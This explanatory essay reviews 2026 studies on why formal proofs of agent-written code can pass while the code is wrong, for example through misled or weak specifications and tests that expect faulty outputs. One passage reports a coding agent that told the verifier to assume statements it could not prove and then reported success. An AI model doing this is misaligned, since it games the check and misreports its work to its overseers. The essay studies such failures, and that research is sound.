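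Suppose a model makes the mistake that 18 of the 48 agent-written programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment shared, and uses the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If a, b and c are the distances between the points and K is the area of the triangle, the circle through the corners has radius abc/(4K). The model writes:

- **Precondition:** the points do not lie in a line (so K > 0), and r > 0.
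- **Postcondition:** the function returns true exactly when abc/(4K) ≤ r.
- **Program:** return true exactly when a²b²c² ≤ 16K²r², which avoids a division and several square roots.

The proof takes three steps:

1. K is positive, so abc/(4K) ≤ r is equivalent to abc ≤ 4Kr.
2. Neither side is negative, so this is equivalent to a²b²c² ≤ 16K²r².
3. That is the program's own test, so the program meets the postcondition on every permitted input.

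In the earlier example, the points are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) and the radius is 2.2. The program compares 400 with about 310 and returns false, as the postcondition requires, even though the points fit inside a circle of that radius centred on (2, 0).

The proof is still useful, because it would fail if the program had 8 where it should have 16. A proof rules out mistakes in translating the specification into code, so a shared error can remain only in the specification.

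A better postcondition would follow the wording of the task and state that the function returns true exactly when some point lies within r of all three given points. Someone could write it without knowing any formula for a circle. The proof would then fail, and the point (2, 0) would show why.

Suppose a separate author wrote the specification and independently had the same 37.5% chance of choosing the wrong circle. The program's author and the specification's author would both choose it 14% of the time and both avoid it 39% of the time. In the remaining cases the proof would fail and someone could investigate. A successful proof would therefore lower the chance of this mistake from 37.5% to 26%. If the specification always repeated the program's choice, a successful proof would not lower it.

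### Faults that passed every proof

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that coding agents wrote in SPARK, a subset of Ada suited to formal proof. The verifier proved all 49,280 statements it had to check, but some faults remained.

One fault was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. The agent's program packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The published test values revealed the fault only for the larger sizes.

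Another error was in the agent's implementation of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. When its program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used program written by other people, the connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and exchanged messages without this failure.

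In both cases the proofs covered only run-time errors, such as reading outside an array. Nobody had specified the packing rule or the key formula as a property to be proved, so these were gaps in the specification rather than misreadings of it. An outside source of correct answers exposed both. Philipp warns that if one agent writes both the program and its tests, a single mistaken belief can make the two agree.

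The agents also found ways around the verifier. In an early version, one agent told the verifier to assume the statements it could not prove and then reported success, but a human reviewer noticed.

### Specifications written beside a faulty program

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the requirement or the code when the two disagree. They collected 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs that people had written for 500 programming-contest problems. Three models received a problem's requirement and one of its programs, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification for a verifier to check.

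A wrong program can pass verification if its specification is *misled* or *weak*. A misled specification copies the program's error, as the postcondition with abc/(4K) does for the circle function. A weak specification is true but requires too little. For the circle function, it might require only that no two points be more than 2r apart whenever the function returns true. The faulty program meets that condition because two points on a circle are never farther apart than its diameter.

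The results for the 903 wrong programs were:

| Specification | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, so verification fails | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Wrong, but verification still fails | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled by the program | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Too weak to expose the error | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Impossible to classify reliably | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Not valid in the specification language | 413 | 176 | 390 |

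Each model wrote a correct specification for about a quarter of the wrong programs. GPT-5.5's true share may be higher, because its specifications were often too complicated for the researchers' checks and some of the 303 unclassified ones may be correct. Wang and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the figures may understate what the models can do.

Misled and weak specifications are the dangerous ones, because the verifier accepts a wrong program. They made up 185 of the 2,709 attempts, or 7%. But only 18% of the correct programs passed, so if half of all programs were wrong, about 27% of those that passed would be wrong. For GPT-5.5 alone, the figure would be 13%.

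Most of the risk lay in simple programs, where proofs are easy. Among programs without branches or loops, 60% of the attempts on correct programs and 28% of those on incorrect ones passed. Programs with nested loops almost never passed, whether correct or not.

Copying the code into the specification can even make a correct program easier to verify. One problem defined a growing pattern of cells step by step and asked for the number of cells. GPT-5.5 followed that definition in its specification, and the verifier could not prove that the specification matched the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1. When the model was given only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately. Judging specifications by how many proofs succeed therefore favours those that repeat the program.

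Wang and colleagues had the models work out the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement before they saw the code. This raised the number of correct specifications for wrong programs only from 676 to 680 across the three models. The total reached 799, or 29%, when the models could also revise their work using the verifier's messages and an AI judge's opinion, although GPT-5.5's count fell from 256 to 251 during these revisions. A failed proof is a useful warning when the program is right, but a model that tries to make the proof succeed for a wrong program may abandon a correct specification.

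In this procedure the models still saw the program before they finished. Hiding it completely makes proofs about loops harder, because they need loop invariants, facts that stay true each time the loop repeats, and these depend on the code. When the models saw only the requirement and the function's inputs and output type, they produced about half as many successful proofs for correct programs, 139 instead of 277 in 1,500 attempts.

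Splitting the work between two authors might avoid this. One could write the postcondition without seeing the code, and the other could read the code and add the invariants. The verifier must also prove the invariants, so a wrong invariant can only make the proof fail, as long as the second author cannot add unproved assumptions or change the postcondition.

For now, a proof of this kind may be weaker evidence than an ordinary review. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to run HoarePrompt, a method in which a model reasons about a program in plain language, on 557 of the programs. It accepted 88% of the correct programs and 6% of the wrong ones. The proof method, also with GPT-5.5, accepted 25% of the correct programs and 4% of the wrong ones in the full collection.

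### Tests that expect the wrong answer

A test consists of an input and an expected output. A model could choose a good input for finding the fault, such as the three points above with a radius of 2.2, but use the wrong circle to work out the expected output. It would then write that the function should return false, so the faulty program would pass the test and a correct one would fail.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models and three collections of Python tasks. From the faulty programs the models had written, they chose the hardest fault to detect for each task. Tests that a model wrote in the same session as the faulty program caught 14% of these faults, while tests written in a new session with only the task description caught 25%. A test counted as catching a fault only if the faulty program failed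 it and a correct program passed it.

Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the problem lay in the tests' expected outputs. Too little testing did not seem to be the cause, since nearly all the test suites ran more than 95% of the program's lines, and the methods that produced more tests did not catch more faults. Asking the model to summarize the code, reason step by step or check its own tests did not make up for having seen the code. Even a deliberately vague task description alone gave better results than the full description together with the code.

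Two other studies support this. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models that saw faulty code wrote an average of 138 tests that confirmed the faulty behaviour and 104 that exposed it. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models received inputs known to trigger the faults and a description of the intended behaviour.

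Starting a new session takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile, but three quarters of the faults in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment still went undetected. This is partly because they selected difficult faults. It is probably also because they kept only tasks on which a model had already failed, and a model that misunderstands a task once is likely to misunderstand it again. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these tasks are inputs with high difficulty. The experiment does not show whether tests by a different model would have caught more.

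### Two readings of the same text

Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, separated the writing of the specification from the writing of the program more strictly. One model, the specifier, read the entry conditions of a clinical trial, such as limits on age or weight, and wrote them as a formula in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Another model, the implementer, read the same text and wrote a program to decide whether a patient qualified. It received the names and types of the specifier's variables but not the limits in the formula. The verifier then checked whether the program always gave the same answer as the formula.

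A trial run showed why the separation mattered. When both models received the same ready-made list of conditions, the program passed on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. They had had no opportunity to disagree about the text. With separate readings of 96 documents, agreement fell sharply:

| Specifier | Implementer | Agreement | One left out a condition | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
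| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

For one clinical trial, patients aged 18 or over were eligible under one reading, and only those under 18 were eligible under the other. The readings agreed much less often when the list of conditions was longer. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, they agreed for 79% of documents with one to three numerical limits, but for only 15% of those with eight or more.

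The table cannot show how differently two models understand a text, because the two roles had different prompts. The specifier had to take the wording literally, while the implementer had to consider the doctors' intentions and could infer limits that the text only implied. Some contradictions may result from these instructions. Swapping GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano also swapped their prompts, so the drop from 53.0% to 14.3% does not show which model reads better. The strongest pair's 34.4% also does not show that mixing models lowers agreement, since Maji did not test either of those models with itself.

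There was no answer key to show which readings were correct. If each text has one right reading, Valentin and colleagues' bound for programs also applies here, and a disagreement rate of 40.7% means that at least 20% of the readings were wrong on average. But the 59.3% on which the models agreed could all be right or all be wrong.

A few agreements were meaningless. In one, the implementer's program called the specifier's formula instead of working out the conditions. In another, the agreed conditions contradicted one another, so no patient could qualify.

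### Comparing several translations of one text

Some systems now use agreement between translations as a safeguard. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe one from Amazon Web Services that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. It works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the policy into logical rules, which people can inspect and correct.
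2. Several models separately translate the chatbot's answer into a logical claim, such as "if the flight was cancelled, the passenger is due a refund".
3. A solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas are consistent, tests how many of the translations support the same claim.
4. The system approves the answer only if enough translations agree and the policy's rules imply the claim.

In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues report results for 563 answers, each checked three times:

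| | One translation | Three translations, all in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved | 27 of 558 (4.8%) | 10 of 558 (1.8%) |
| Right answers approved | 317 of 1,131 (28.0%) | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 7.8% | 5.6% |

The paper reports the improvement as a rise in "soundness" from 98.4% to 99.4%. Soundness here is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a system that never approved anything would score 100%. Requiring agreement removed nearly two thirds of the wrong approvals but also almost half of the right ones, so an approval became only slightly more likely to be right. That may be worthwhile for an airline that can pass doubtful answers to its staff.

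If three translations each independently led to a wrong approval 4.8% of the time, all three would do so together, on average, far less than once in 558 decisions. This happened ten times in the real system. The models may have shared misreadings, or the policy rules may have been wrong. All three translations used the same rules, which no person had corrected for this test, so a mistake in them would affect every translation and comparing the translations would not reveal it.

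In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model translate a sentence into logic, back into ordinary language and into logic again. They then check whether the two formulas are equivalent, which can catch unstable translations. But if the first formula describes the circle through three points when the original sentence meant something else, an accurate translation back will describe that circle too, and the second formula will match the first.

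*NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several generators write formulas and shows them where the formulas differ in meaning until they agree on one. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered collections. The final agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than initial agreement would be, because the generators have influenced one another by then.

Something other than a language model can supply the second version. *FOL-Proof* (2026) derives possible readings from a separate grammatical analysis of the sentence and checks the model's formula against them. If the analysis is incomplete, it gives no verdict. This should help with mistakes that models share about sentence structure, but analysing the grammar of "contained within or on a circle" does not show how to compute the smallest circle.

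### Ambiguities that appear as disagreements

When two careful readers disagree, the text may be unclear. Disagreements between Hickey's drawing programs revealed gaps in their specification. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for such gaps in the standards for 5G mobile networks in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* These standards define the format of each message exactly but explain in ordinary prose what a computer should do when it receives one.

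Their tool, SpecLens, treats the prose as a description of states and transitions. It uses a language model to look for gaps and forks. A gap is a combination of a state and a permitted message for which the text gives no rule, and a fork is one for which it allows two or more incompatible responses. For each gap or fork, the model lists the possible responses, and an ordinary program works out whether another computer could detect the difference. SpecLens then designs a test to tell the responses apart.

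One model produced 197 proposals from 36 procedures. Two experts read the standard and both accepted 145 of them. A comparison of the code in OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, two existing programs written by separate groups, confirmed another 40, bringing the total to 185. Dang and colleagues also tested the two programs using findings from three models, and confirmed 60 cases in which the programs behaved differently.

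In one case, the network tells a base station to close several of a phone's data sessions, but one of them no longer exists. OpenAirInterface ignores the missing session and closes the others. srsRAN rejects the whole command and disconnects the phone. The standard does not specify which response is correct, so checking either program against it would not reveal a fault.

Such a test confirms an ambiguity only if the two programs resolved it differently. If both teams made the same choice, the ambiguity stays hidden until a third team chooses otherwise, and Dang and colleagues do not know how many ambiguities they missed.

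The three models often found different gaps. Only 5–17% of the gaps were found by all three, and 28–54% by at least two, depending on how strictly the researchers matched the findings. A second model therefore adds a lot when the job is to raise questions. The results for Amazon's system suggest that it adds less when the job is to approve an answer, because models that notice different problems can still overlook the same one.

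More findings also mean more false alarms. When two of the strongest models searched whole standards without SpecLens's structure, fewer than half of their 530 findings were real. In many of the others, the models reported an omission where the standard deliberately allows freedom.

### A second author for the specification

Specifications written by two sessions of the same model fall somewhere between two earlier cases in how independent they are. Ramamoorthy's group used specifications that were written separately, while Kelly used three by one author. The two sessions work separately but share the same weights.

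Specifications written by models from different companies can still share omissions. In one example from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), the input was a list of rectangles, and the task guaranteed that all but one of them shared a common point. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both left this guarantee out of their specifications. On another problem, GPT-5.3-Codex and Kimi K2.6 wrote different postconditions, but neither required the program to find the best rectangle, so a verifier would have accepted a program that returned a poor one. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common such omissions are.

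*HyperLogic* (2026) combined separate translations by two models with several rounds of checking and expert review, but warns that shared misinterpretations may remain.

Specifications written by people are also unreliable as a reference. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three coding agents to check CLEVER, a collection of 161 programming tasks with human-written specifications. They found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. For another 13 tasks, the description allowed a valid reading that differed from the one used by the person who wrote the specification.

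The agents themselves wrote specifications that seemed valid for 87–99% of the tasks. But a new session of the same model judged each agent's specifications, and it might have misread a task in the same way. Sosso and colleagues inspected the best agent's work for obvious errors, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Asking Claude to list up to four possible readings of a task produced a match in only nine of the 24 tasks where it had failed to match a sound human specification. In the first round, when the models' specifications differed from the human ones, Claude's were usually stricter and GPT-5.4's were usually looser. Comparing specifications from two such models could expose differences that repeated attempts by one of them would miss.

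Checking a specification against trusted examples takes less work than writing a complete second specification. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether specifications accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. The best model's specifications passed for 46 of 164 tasks. That figure is a poor measure of their quality, because even the human specifications passed the tests with right outputs for only 50 tasks. In many cases the models could not complete the necessary proofs. But for simple functions, a single example can be enough. The three points with a radius of 2.2 and the answer "true" would refute the wrong circle, if the answer came from someone who had not made the same mistake.

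In Littlewood and Rushby's argument about a possibly perfect channel, a misreading that reaches both channels counts toward C, the probability of a common fault. A second specification by a separate author might reduce C, but none of these experiments measured by how much, or compared a person with a model as the second author.

The strongest argument for involving a human is that the text doesn't answer some questions. An and colleagues studied an airline's refund policy that offered a possible refund after a delay of five hours, but didn't make clear whether this applied to passengers who travelled anyway. More models could detect the ambiguity, but only the airline could decide whether those passengers were covered.

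After a person spent several hours correcting the rules for that policy, the system approved 20 of 44 right answers, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong answers, down from two. The sample is very small, and the person had used some of the test questions while making the corrections.
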